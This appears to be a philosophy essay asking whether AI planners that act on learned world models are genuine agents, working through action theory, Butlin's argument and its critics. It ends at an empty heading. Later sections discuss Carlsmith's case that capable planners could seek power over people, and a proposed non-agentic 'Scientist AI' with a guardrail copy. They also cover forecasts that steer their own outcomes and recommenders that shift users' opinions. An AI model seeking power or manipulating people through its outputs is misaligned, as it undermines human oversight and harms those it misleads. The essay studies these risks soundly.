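# Whether artificial systems that build world models and act on them could be genuine agents

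## The question and the terms it needs

Agency is the capacity to act. Stepping off a kerb is an action, but being blown off it by a gust of wind is not. People have this capacity, and on most views so do many animals. Whether a machine could have it is an old question, which has become sharper with artificial systems that learn how their surroundings respond to what they do and use what they have learned to choose what to do next. Engineers call the learned part a world model. Would such a system be a genuine agent, one that really has the capacity to act, or would "agent" only be a convenient way of talking about it? If it were an agent, what more would it take for its agency to be autonomous, with actions and goals that come from the system itself and not from its designer or user?

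### What "agent" means

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "agent", which in computer science covers nearly anything that senses and acts. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. An agent in this sense needs sensors, which supply it with percepts, and actuators, which affect its surroundings. Formally, it is anything that implements a function from histories of percepts to actions. Roli's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks when its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. A table with four entries is enough to run it, and calling it an agent in this sense does not imply that it wants a clean floor.

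The philosophical sense is much narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the contemporary discussion goes back mainly to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action in terms of intentional action. On the standard conception that grew out of their work, a being is an agent if it can act intentionally, and the things it does by accident count as its actions only because it does them by doing something on purpose. If you turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because you meant to turn on the light. Anscombe and Davidson also tied acting intentionally to acting for a reason, which means acting because one represents something that counts in favour of the action, given one's goals.

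Davidson's work is also the basis for a causal account that philosophers now call the standard theory of action. On this account, an event is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way and make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. In the simplest version, these states are a desire and a belief. For example, a woman's desire for coffee and her belief that the machine in the corridor dispenses it cause her to walk there. Michael Bratman and others have added intentions as a further kind of state, because settled plans seem to guide conduct over time in a way that desires and beliefs alone do not explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, causal theories may be the most widely accepted accounts of intentional action. Some philosophers instead hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason, and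 others that the agent as a whole causes the action, rather than any state within the agent.

The standard theory is attractive for questions about machines because it requires only the right functional organisation, in which certain states would cause certain movements in the right way, whatever the system is made of. The hard part is whether anything inside an artificial system counts as a belief or desire. Most defenders of the theory are realists, who require internal states that actually represent something. Davidson also required linguistic competence, and so allowed the relevant attitudes only to humans. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is less demanding, requiring only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a thing predicts its behaviour well.

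The phrase "in the right way" raises a problem that the theory has faced for decades. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to rid himself of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and so intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. The right mental states caused the right movement, but letting go was not something he did. Similarly, a robot's planning software might select a left turn, but the computation could overheat the processor and jam a wheel, making the robot swerve left. Its world model played a part in the turn, but the turn was a malfunction. So finding a world model in a system, even one that affects the output, does not show that the system acts for a reason, because the content of the model's predictions must produce the choice.

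The standard theory may also be too strict. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms. The weakest form that philosophers usually recognise is minimal agency, in which a system pursues a goal by affecting its surroundings, without beliefs or deliberation. A robot might have only that. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, tries to avoid the dispute by counting an AI system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. Ward treats this as essentially equivalent to saying that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals. This seems a sensible working definition for engineers, but it cannot settle whether the agency is genuine, because a realist will reject that equivalence.

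The dispute matters for moral status, responsibility and risk. Robert Long and colleagues, in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), treat "robust" agency, alongside consciousness, as a possible basis for moral patienthood, the status of a being that matters morally for its own sake. If agency can suffice without consciousness, a planning system could have moral claims even if it feels nothing, though Long and colleagues concede that this is the more controversial of the two routes. Responsibility also depends on agency. When a delivery robot runs over someone's foot, people blame the maker or the operator, and the robot could share the blame only if it acted in some full sense. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that power helps with a wide range of objectives, so a capable planner that understood what power over people would bring it could have an incentive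 to seek it. The argument concerns systems with "agentic planning", which use models of the world to make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives. This excludes thermostats and programs that only write a business plan on request. But Carlsmith requires only that a system come close enough to such planning for predictions based on it to hold. For this kind of risk, a good enough imitation of an agent is as dangerous as a genuine one, although the difference could be decisive for moral status and blame.

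### States, actions and world models

The engineering vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn by trial and error which actions to take. In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw defines the terms in a way that applies to both animals and machines. At each moment the task is in some state, s, such as a position in a maze. The system takes an action, a, and the task moves to a new state, s'. The transition function, P(s'|s,a), gives the true probability of each next state given the present state and the action. In a maze, this function describes the layout. For a rat at a lever, it includes the chance that a press brings food. Reward is a number that measures how much an outcome is worth to the system, and the reward function, R(s), gives the average reward in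 each state.

A policy is the rule or network that maps what a system has observed to what it does. In Daw's framework, it can depend on the present state alone, because the past affects the future only through that state (the Markov property). A robot with one camera seldom sees the whole state, so Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lets the policy depend on the full history of observations and actions. Zhu's policy is also goal-conditioned, meaning that it takes the task as an input, so the same network behaves differently when given a different goal.

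A world model is an internal model that predicts what state of the environment will follow from a given state and action. It is the system's own estimate of the transition function, so it may be wrong. Many researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu notes that it is applied to video generators, learned simulators, and models that produce future observations and actions together, and defines a world model broadly enough to cover them all, as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A network trained on film of a kitchen could fit this broader definition and may predict quite well that a cup near the edge of a table will fall, yet have no input for the system's own actions. To help a system choose what to do, a model has to make different predictions for different actions.

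The idea is older than artificial intelligence as a field. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by modelling. A person translates an external process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back, as when an engineer builds a bridge to a design. Craik used "model" to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, even if it looks different. For example, Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, reproduces the rise and fall of the tide at a given place by combining oscillations of various frequencies. Modelling lets an engineer try out a bridge in thought instead of building one after another and sending a train over each. Craik suggested that an organism that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible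 actions can likewise try out alternatives, conclude which is best, and react to situations before they arise.

Craik offered this as a hypothesis and admitted that there was little evidence for it from anatomy and electrophysiology. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, because a model differs from the process it imitates. He did not think prediction was unique to minds, since the tide predictor does it too. But the tide predictor only traces the water level. It has no model of its own possible actions and does not act on its predictions, while Craik's organism runs through what it might do and uses the result to choose.

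### A robot at a junction

Forward search is the modern name for that last step: choosing an action by using a world model to predict and compare the outcomes of the alternatives. A small invented case shows the arithmetic. A delivery robot comes to a junction. If it turns left, it has a 0.9 chance of reaching a parcel worth 10. If it turns right, it has a 0.8 chance of reaching a parcel worth 6. A failed trip earns nothing. The robot's world model holds the two probabilities, its reward function holds the two worths, and it multiplies them:

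left: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

right: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8

It turns left. Most real tasks run for more than one step, and then the value of an action has to include whatever may follow from it. The usual formula, which Daw also gives in a version of his own, is

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ × Σ P(s'|s,a) × [the highest Q(s',a') for any action a']

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, the sum Σ runs over every possible next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The reward at the junction is 0, and each trip ends after one move, in a state whose value is just its reward. With no discounting (γ = 1), the formula therefore gives the same 9 and 4.8 as before. Longer tasks soon require much more computation. A robot that faced ten two-way junctions in a row would have 1,024 routes to compare. Daw explains that learning the model is easier than choosing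 an action with it, because learning only requires the system to track what each single step leads to, while choosing requires it to string the steps together.

A robot can also choose without a world model, using model-free methods that learn values or a policy directly from past reward. Suppose a second robot has made the same deliveries many times and stored a running average of the reward from each turn. Its averages will be close to 9 and 4.8, which we will treat as exact, so it also turns left. Someone watching the two robots would see no difference. The planner is model-based because it chooses by consulting a world model, whereas the second robot looks up which turn has the higher stored value.

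Then the left-hand parcel becomes worthless, perhaps because the customer has cancelled the order, and the operators send the news to both robots. In the planner the news changes one number, the worth of that parcel, from 10 to 0. The next time it reaches the junction, left comes out at 0.9 × 0 = 0 against 4.8 for right, and it turns right at once. The model-free robot has nowhere to put the news. Its stored 9 blends how likely the parcel was with how much it was worth, and nothing in the robot keeps the two apart. It can only go left, come back with nothing, and adjust:

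new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

The 0.2 is the learning rate, the share of the gap that the robot closes on each trip. Since the reward is now always 0, every trip to the left reduces the value to four-fifths of what it was.

| Trip after the change | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Turn | Value of left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.8 | left | 7.2 |
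| 2 | 7.2 | 4.8 | left | 5.76 |
| 3 | 5.76 | 4.8 | left | 4.61 |
| 4 | 4.61 | 4.8 | right | 4.61 |

That makes three wasted trips before it switches. With a learning rate of 0.1, there would be six. A change in the route has much the same effect as a change in the parcel. If the parcel had kept its value but a flood had cut the chance of getting through on the left to 0.3, the planner would have compared 3 with 4.8 and turned right once its operators had entered the new figure. The model-free robot would have adjusted only after failed trips on the left.

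### Goal-directed action and habit

Psychologists use this difference to sort animal behaviour. In the outcome-devaluation test, they train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less desirable, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and see whether it keeps pressing. The rat must have no chance to relearn at the lever during the test, because a few disappointing presses would correct even a habit, as the three wasted trips did for the robot. Daw reports that experimenters have found both results. Heavily trained rats keep pressing for food they do not currently want, as they would if they were acting from habit. In other conditions rats take the change into account, so they must be using some knowledge of what the lever produces. Edward Tolman argued similarly in 1948 that rats planned their way through mazes with a learned "cognitive map", because they found new routes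 when experimenters blocked an old one or opened a shortcut.

The test measures behaviour, and Daw keeps the behavioural findings separate from claims about the processes underneath. That separation matters even more with machines. Suppose engineers train a goal-conditioned network at the junction, giving it the worth of each parcel as part of its input and varying the two values over thousands of combinations. It will learn to turn left whenever 0.9 times the left parcel's worth exceeds 0.8 times the right parcel's. If the left parcel is then made worthless, the network will turn right at once and pass the devaluation test, although it may contain no step at which it predicts an outcome and compares it with another. (Its weights would have to reflect the two probabilities somehow, and whether that already amounts to having a world model is a harder question.) An immediate switch is therefore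 evidence of forward search but not proof, and it is stronger evidence when it follows a kind of change that the training did not cover.

Philosophers are interested in the goal-directed cases because of the information they require. Daw, drawing on the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, takes truly goal-directed behaviour to reflect two pieces of information, that the action leads to the outcome and that the outcome is desirable. In the planning robot, the world model holds the first and the reward function holds the second, and they closely resemble the belief and the desire of the standard theory. The model-free robot has only its 9, which represents neither a parcel nor a way of getting to one. The planner turns left because it represents the left turn as leading to a parcel and the parcel as worth having, and if either figure falls far enough, it goes the other way.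 The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that such states do more than resemble beliefs and desires, and that some systems that choose this way act for reasons.

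## The argument that planning with a world model is acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) assumes that agency has a range of forms, so a machine can have a simple form and lack a richer one. He argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment for forward search are capable of a further form, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

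An earlier paper, Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), defends the weaker claim more fully. It contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Both kinds of system learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which would make both of them agents by criteria Butlin takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Butlin counts only the reinforcement learners as agents, because their outputs affect the inputs they receive next and they learn to exploit this. An image classifier's label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph it receives next. A delivery robot trained by reinforcement learning, for example, may learn to stop at a charging point before a long trip. Charging earns no reward in itself but makes later rewards possible, so the robot has become sensitive to the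 instrumental value of its outputs. A model-free robot can learn this too, by storing a high value for the turn towards the charger. It would then be a minimal agent, although Butlin's argument about reasons would not extend to it.

That argument has four premises:

1. A system acts for a reason when its behaviour results from its representing facts that favour that behaviour, given its goals.
2. Forward search works in this way. The system represents what each action would lead to and how valuable that would be, and it selects an action accordingly.
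3. Acting for reasons is a form of genuine agency.
4. Some artificial systems choose by forward search.

It follows that some artificial systems are genuine agents. The delivery robot at its junction illustrates premise 2, because it turns left based on its representations of the chance of reaching a parcel and the parcel's worth. Butlin concludes that systems of this kind act for reasons, because their behaviour rests on representations of "facts which count in favour of their actions" (quoted in Leonard Dung, *Understanding Artificial Agency*, 2024).

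The "facts" in premise 1 have to include whatever the system represents as a fact, whether or not it is true. Suppose workmen block the left-hand corridor overnight and nobody tells the robot. Its model still gives the left turn a 0.9 chance of success, so it turns left, although no fact favours doing so. The blockage is a reason for the robot to turn right, but the robot does not have that reason. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* draws this distinction between there being a reason for an agent to do something and the agent's having it. People are often in the same position. A woman who runs for a train she doesn't know has been cancelled still runs for a reason.

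Premise 1 is also specifically about motivating reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses this term for reasons that an agent takes to favour an action and that guide her in acting. Other reasons explain behaviour without motivating it, as when a jammed wheel explains why a robot swerved.

### Two recent definitions of agency

Two more recent papers also make the modelling of alternatives central to agency. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) treats agency as a genuine kind whose members share a function, whatever they are made of. The paper looks for the kind's essential property, which it also calls "super-explanatory", meaning that this single property accounts for the many others that members share, as the molecular structure of water accounts for its boiling point and its power to dissolve salt. Davoody Beni proposes that for agency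 this property is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, that is, to represent what would happen if one did this or that. The definition draws on computational neuroscience and deliberately covers artificial as well as natural agents. If it is correct, it explains why forward search should matter so much, which Butlin's argument otherwise leaves unexplained, because the other marks of agency would depend on the ability that forward search uses.

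Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, ask what agency requires physically. They assume three necessary conditions. An agent has to be capable of building a world model, of predicting with its help what each of its options would probably lead to, and of reliably carrying out the option with the highest expected utility. They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, exercise is worth +5 and getting wet is worth −10, so a wet walk is worth −5 and a dry one +5:

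walking: 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

If the bus scores higher than −3, the rational choice is the bus. The calculation has the same form as the robot's. Adlam and colleagues point out that to compare the two options, the person has to start twice from the same picture of the morning, adding herself on foot the first time and on the bus the second, so deliberation requires copies of the world model. An ordinary computer can make these copies easily, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. This is one reason Adlam and colleagues deny that a purely quantum system could be an agent.

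They also explain why a stored table of responses is a poor substitute for a model. The table would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays, timing and goals, and in any situation it did not cover, the system could only interpolate from existing entries. A system with a model can work out the effect of a combination it has never encountered. Adlam and colleagues accept that this is a difference of degree, because modelling also relies on similarities to earlier cases.

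Their conditions could not replace premise 1, however, because Butlin's argument needs a sufficient condition for agency. Theirs are only necessary, so a system that meets them might still not be an agent. Davoody Beni's definition would supply a sufficient condition if having the essential property is enough to belong to the kind.

The three accounts disagree about the model-free robot. Butlin can count it as a minimal agent because it has learned the instrumental value of its turns. It makes no counterfactual models, so it falls outside Davoody Beni's kind, and it fails the first condition of Adlam and colleagues. Adlam and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the only correct notion of agency, so their disagreement with Butlin is partly about which notion is useful for which purpose. Davoody Beni's account is harder to reconcile with the others because it aims to identify the genuine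 kind.

Suppose engineers fit a robot with a module that predicts the outcome of both turns, but leave the steering to a fixed rule, "always turn left". The robot has the ability that Davoody Beni treats as essential, so it is an agent if that ability is sufficient. Adlam and colleagues would exclude it because it selects the better action only by luck. On Butlin's account, it does not act for reasons, because its predictions do not influence the turn. This seems right, so a definition based on counterfactual models must also require that the models guide what the system does.

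A planner whose engineers wrote its whole map by hand would cause a different disagreement. Adlam and colleagues set learning aside, so such a planner could meet their conditions as long as it kept track of its own position and surroundings. Dung, who says he follows Butlin on this point, holds that behaviour that fits instrumental relationships counts towards agency only if the system has learned that behaviour.

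### Whether the reasons belong to the system

A motivating reason is something that the agent takes to favour an action. The robot's figure of 9 makes it turn left, but it is not obvious that the robot takes anything to favour turning left. Dung argues that forward search does not establish this. He divides agency into five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's mediation), planning, and intentionality (the ability to act for reasons). He calls choosing an action by calculating the value of its possible outcomes "goal-directed control". He counts this as a high level of goal-directedness but denies that it amounts to intentionality.

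Human movement shows why Dung wants to distinguish calculating outcomes from acting for a reason. When you reach for a cup, your brain may calculate the possible outcomes of different movements using motor representations that you can neither experience nor reflect on. If calculating outcomes were enough for acting for a reason, you would make each small correction of your elbow for a reason, which is hard to believe. Your reason for reaching is that you want a drink and the cup has water in it. Dung concludes that a system's reasons must be, or be represented by, mental states that cause its behaviour and are reasons for the system itself.

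Dung breaks this into two requirements. The first is that the system has beliefs. He adopts an account of belief by the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak that does not demand states exactly like human ones. The system's information must be separate enough from its motivation that the same piece of information can combine with different goals and with other information. The information must also have some structure, typically with elements that represent objects or properties. Finally, the system must detect new information, group it by what it concerns, and adjust its states to new evidence. The delivery robot meets some of these conditions, since it stores the chance of getting through on the left separately from the value of the parcel there. Dung thinks it conceivable that some current or near-future model-based systems meet all of them.

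The second requirement is harder for a machine of this kind to meet. Drawing on Christine Korsgaard, Dung suggests that acting for reasons might require the ability to represent one's reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them as a result. For example, a person may notice that she is about to turn down a job because a rival suggested it, and ask whether that is any reason to turn it down. The delivery robot has a figure for the left turn and a figure for the right, and it picks the larger. It does not represent the first figure as counting in favour of anything, and it cannot reject the figure for failing to do so. Dung proposes that beliefs and this reflective ability are together sufficient for intentional agency, but he leaves open whether they are also necessary.

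His objection shows that the argument may use "acting for reasons" in two different senses. Many philosophers accept premise 3 because they understand the phrase in a demanding sense, which requires that a person can consider and endorse her reasons. Premise 1 defines it in a thinner sense that a search procedure can satisfy. If the argument uses the thinner sense throughout, premise 3 needs its own defence. Using the demanding sense instead would make premise 3 safe but premise 1 doubtful. According to Dung, Butlin grants that philosophers often conceive of intentional action more demandingly than he does.

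One defence of the thin sense appeals to animals and infants. Suppose a one-year-old pulls a cloth towards her when a toy is on it, but not when the toy is beside it. She pulls because she wants the toy and pulling will bring it. We explain adults' actions in the same way, and the explanation seems true of the infant, even though she cannot consider whether her reason is a good one. The same goes for a rat that stops pressing a lever once it has eaten its fill of the food the lever delivers. If either acts for a reason, then acting for a reason does not require reflection.

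Some philosophers would accept these observations but deny that the infant acts for a reason. Stephen Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* distinguishes actions done for reasons from purposive actions that are "information-based but unreflective", which occur because they are in fact reasonable. Butterfill holds that someone who acts for a reason is aware of having reasons, even if they are not uppermost in her mind. She also characteristically feels that what she is doing is reasonable and knows that she could explain herself if she had to. On this view, the infant's pull would be purposive and based on information but not done for a reason, and the same would probably be true of a planning robot's actions.

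This shows that the appeal to infants cannot force an opponent to give up the demanding use of "reason". But even on that use, the infant's pull is still an action, and she would still be an agent. An opponent who puts the robot in the same category as the infant has therefore conceded that it acts. The argument could then drop the word "reason" and go from forward search to purposive action, and from purposive action to genuine agency. *Two ways of relating to (and acting for) reasons* offers another reply to the opponent by arguing that agents can relate to their reasons in more than one way, and that taking them as one's own is only the traditional case. Dung's framework also allows for agency without reflection, since a system that plans but cannot reflect may still score highly on several of his dimensions.

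The reply is weaker against the elbow example. Showing that infants act for reasons without reflection does not show that forward search is enough, because an infant also has needs, feelings and a body to keep alive, and any of these might be what makes her reasons hers. To keep premise 1, its defender has to explain why a calculation in the robot counts as acting for a reason and a calculation in the motor system does not. The best available explanation seems to be that the robot's search determines what the whole robot does, given the whole robot's goals, whereas the motor system's calculation determines only how to carry out something the person is already doing. Premise 1 would then apply only to searches that govern what the whole system does. The delivery robot meets this condition, but a planning module inside a larger machine might not. This restriction removes the counterexample,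 but it does not prove that governing the whole system is enough to make a reason the system's own.

### What gives the model its content

Premise 2 assumes that the figures in the robot's model represent corridors and parcels. A number in a memory chip is not about a parcel just because an engineer has labelled it "left parcel". Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, argue that the predictive models in reinforcement learning do not represent things in the real world. The "environment" in the formalism is a set of states defined by the algorithm's specification. They call this a synthetic environment, and hold that the model predicts how it will change in response to the system's actions. Even if the synthetic environment represents the physical one, they add, the model may not, because representing something does not automatically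 mean representing what that thing represents. They also note that the predictions have no existing targets, since they concern futures that may never come about. If they are right, the robot represents no fact about any corridor, and premise 2 fails as it stands.

The point about futures is easier to answer. What counts for or against an action is what it would lead to, and that can be a fact even if nobody performs the action. A hiker who considers jumping a ditch and decides against it has represented a jump that never happens, but she still has a good reason to walk round, because she would have landed in the water.

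Their point about value also does not refute premise 2. They argue that a reward does not indicate an independent feature of the world. Sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey and not for a cat, and neither animal is making a mistake. But the premise does not require the robot to be right that parcels are worth having. On the standard theory, a desire for coffee can help make sense of a walk to the machine without being true, and the phrase "given its goals" in premise 1 allows for this.

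The synthetic environment is the more serious difficulty. Rusanen and colleagues accept that success at real tasks often requires the synthetic environment to correspond sufficiently to the physical one, and that sensors can carry information about the physical one. But a state can carry information about something without representing it. Smoke carries information about fire but, unlike a representation, it can't be false. For a state to be a representation, something has to determine what it is supposed to be about, so that it can be right or wrong.

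An influential theory, teleosemantics, bases that standard on functions. A state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, and its function comes from its history. In the usual example, if a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, the same pattern in a frog today has the function of carrying that information. It represents a fly even when a drifting seed sets it off, in which case it misrepresents the seed as a fly. Training could give functions to a network's internal states, as natural selection did to the frog's. If training preserves an internal state of the robot because the state carries information about whether the left-hand corridor is clear, the state acquires the function of representing that.

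In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Butlin argued that language models such as GPT-3 cannot understand human languages because they perform only linguistic tasks. What a system can represent depends on what it does, so a robot that learns by moving among corridors and parcels is much better placed to represent them than a system that only continues text. In a related objection, Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that teleosemantics gained its credibility from its application to organisms that had to feed and flee, and that it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems that training selects for linguistic adequacy. This objection is weaker against a robot whose rewards depend on where it goes. But Cojocariu also regards grounding, the connection between a system's states and the world, as an achievement of organisms, which would exclude the robot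 because it is not an organism.

If content comes from training, premise 2 can be true without anyone interpreting the robot, because the part its states played in its learning makes them about corridors. But the view also implies, surprisingly, that an exact duplicate of the trained robot that came together by chance would not act for a reason. The duplicate would turn left at the junction after the same calculation, but its states would represent nothing because they have no history of selection. It is also unclear what training selected the original robot's states for. If training shaped the model only to predict reward, its states may have the function of tracking reward and not parcels. The robot would then represent the left turn as leading to more reward without representing anything at the end of the corridor. That might still satisfy premise 2, but the robot's reason would be much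 poorer than the one we are inclined to ascribe to it.

A paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, derives content from the intentions of designers, deployers and users instead. On this account, an AI system is an artefact, and its "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, its function is to answer them, even if it was trained to predict the next word. The function of a component inside the system is then whatever it does that contributes to the purpose of the whole.

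One objection is that engineers rarely know what the components of a trained network do, so they can hardly intend the components to do it. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals serve that purpose by forming those structures, so forming them is the minerals' function. In the same way, a state in the robot can have the function of carrying information about a corridor even if no engineer has ever identified that state, and it misrepresents the corridor if it fails to perform that function.

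The two theories can disagree about what a machine represents. Suppose engineers train a planning robot to steer round crates in a warehouse, and a hospital then uses it to steer round beds. An internal state that responds to large obstacles now responds to a bed. If training fixes content, the state may still represent a crate, and the robot goes round the bed because it falsely represents a crate in its way. If deployment fixes content, the state correctly represents a bed. Either way, the robot takes the same route, and something it represents favours going round. So the dispute affects which reason the robot has, but does not by itself decide whether it has one.

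The deployment theory raises a different problem, about whether the robot's agency is genuine. If the robot's states are about beds only because the hospital uses it to avoid them, its reasons seem to be borrowed from other agents. A shopping list represents milk because somebody wrote it with milk in mind, and the list has no reason to buy milk. The robot differs from the list in that its representations control its own behaviour. People also borrow content. Hilary Putnam pointed out that someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still mean elms by "elm", because experts can tell them apart. Such a person can go to a nursery for the reason that it sells elms, so borrowed content does not rule out acting for a reason. But she borrows the content of only some words and has perceptions and wants of her own, while on the deployment theory all the robot's content would depend on what others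 intend. The theory is therefore compatible with premise 2 but makes premise 3 harder to defend, because it is less clear that acting on wholly borrowed content is genuine agency.

How much this matters depends on why one would accept the deployment theory. The main reason given in the conference paper is that researchers who examine the inside of AI systems want to predict failures and improve performance in current use, and the history of training is often irrelevant to those aims. That is a good reason for an engineer to describe the robot's states in terms of beds, but a weaker one for deciding what the states mean when the question is whether the robot has reasons of its own. The history of how a state came to guide behaviour seems more relevant to that question. There are also alternatives to these two theories. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever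 (2024) hold that what determines content in AI systems will be to some extent alien to what determines it in humans. A planner might then represent its options in terms that no human word captures. Butlin's argument could allow for that, provided that the planner's states still represent what its actions lead to and can be wrong about it.

### The empirical premise

The delivery robot satisfies premise 4 by stipulation, but researchers would have to check whether a real machine does. Dung notes that they can distinguish goal-directed control from habit either by examining the algorithm or by testing behaviour, for instance with outcome devaluation. Examining the algorithm is straightforward when engineers wrote the search themselves, but much harder when a network may have learned a search procedure in training. The timing of the search also matters. A robot might use its world model only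 during training, to practise on simulated trips, and then reach the junction with a finished policy that no longer uses the model. Forward search would help to explain how the robot got that policy, but the robot would not be choosing by forward search when it turned left.

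## World models without agency, and agency without world models

A system can predict the world well without being an agent. A weather simulator, for example, contains an excellent world model in the broad sense. It computes tomorrow's pressure, temperature and wind from today's, but it does not pursue any goal. When it forecasts a flood, it does nothing to cause or prevent the flood.

The simulator has no input for its own actions, so it arguably lacks a world model in the strict sense. A video model that generates interactive scenes meets the stricter condition, because it predicts what will follow from a given state and action. When the user presses a key, the model produces the next frames as they would look if the viewer had stepped forward or turned left. But the user chooses the actions, and the model will show a walk off a cliff as readily as a walk around it. To be an agent, the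 system would also need something that compares the predicted outcomes and chooses between them.

A language model trained only to predict text is a harder case, because its predictions can look like actions. When it writes a long passage, each word it produces becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so its outputs affect its later inputs. Butlin still denies that it is an agent. In training, the text came from a fixed collection and the model's guesses did not change what followed, so it could not learn to produce one word in order to make a later one possible. Butlin adds that a model might learn to consider which words could follow a candidate before choosing it, but if it did so only to make its next word more likely to be correct, it would still not be trying to influence anything. The argument does not extend to chatbots that developers have trained further by reinforcement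 learning.

### A world model built to have no goals

If a system can predict without pursuing goals, engineers could try to build one that only predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for safety. Its "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the available data, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and a drug has a 30% chance of causing harm according to one and 2% according to the other. The system should report 16%, whereas an ordinary network might settle on one theory and confidently report 2%.

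Bengio and colleagues describe three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do to the world) and goal-directedness. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. They argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way that agents are. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only "actions" would be to report probabilities.

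Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn their non-agentic predictor into an agent, even by accident. This would only take a program that repeatedly queried the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carried out the answer, and fed the results back in. Butlin describes a similar route to agency for a chatbot that can predict how people will respond to it. If the chatbot could also evaluate possible future states of the conversation and use both abilities to choose its words, it would be taking instrumental actions. In both cases it seems right to say that the whole assembly acts and that the predictor is one of its parts. The predictor itself would then not be an agent, but the safety concern would remain because the assembly could do whatever a planner can. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the system as a guardrail that estimates the probability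 of harm and blocks an answer if that probability is too high. They add that technical measures will not suffice without law and regulation.

The other worry is that a system may influence the world just by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, whom Bengio and colleagues cite, pointed out that one can view even a question-answering machine as an agent that acts through its users. For example, a panic can ruin a sound bank. If the system publishes a 90% chance that the bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%, but if it publishes 5%, they leave their money in and the chance is 5%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives, and any hidden preference could.

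Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking for the probability on the assumption that the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. That question has a single correct answer. But if the answer is 20%, and publishing that figure is enough to start the panic, the system has answered correctly and still misled everyone who relies on the figure. The remedy therefore makes forecasts less useful when they affect what happens. A second copy of the system could check whether releasing the figure would do harm, but it would then be deciding what people are told.

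Their system also keeps no memory between questions, and it learns from a fixed set of data instead of from the effects of its answers. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that suggests learning from recorded data is not a sufficient safeguard by itself. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, had earlier proposed with others that engineers reward a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But engineers would probably fit that model to past clicks. If recommendations began to change people's opinions in a different way, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the policy. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, even though it was never rewarded for a real click.

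The Scientist AI, by contrast, is not meant to maximise clicks or anything else in the world. Its best protection is that each question has one correct probability, which does not depend on any preference. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training can only approximate that probability, and researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in narrow fields. I think the proposal succeeds as a description of a world model without agency, but I am much less certain that a powerful system could remain one in use.

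### Agents that do not model the world

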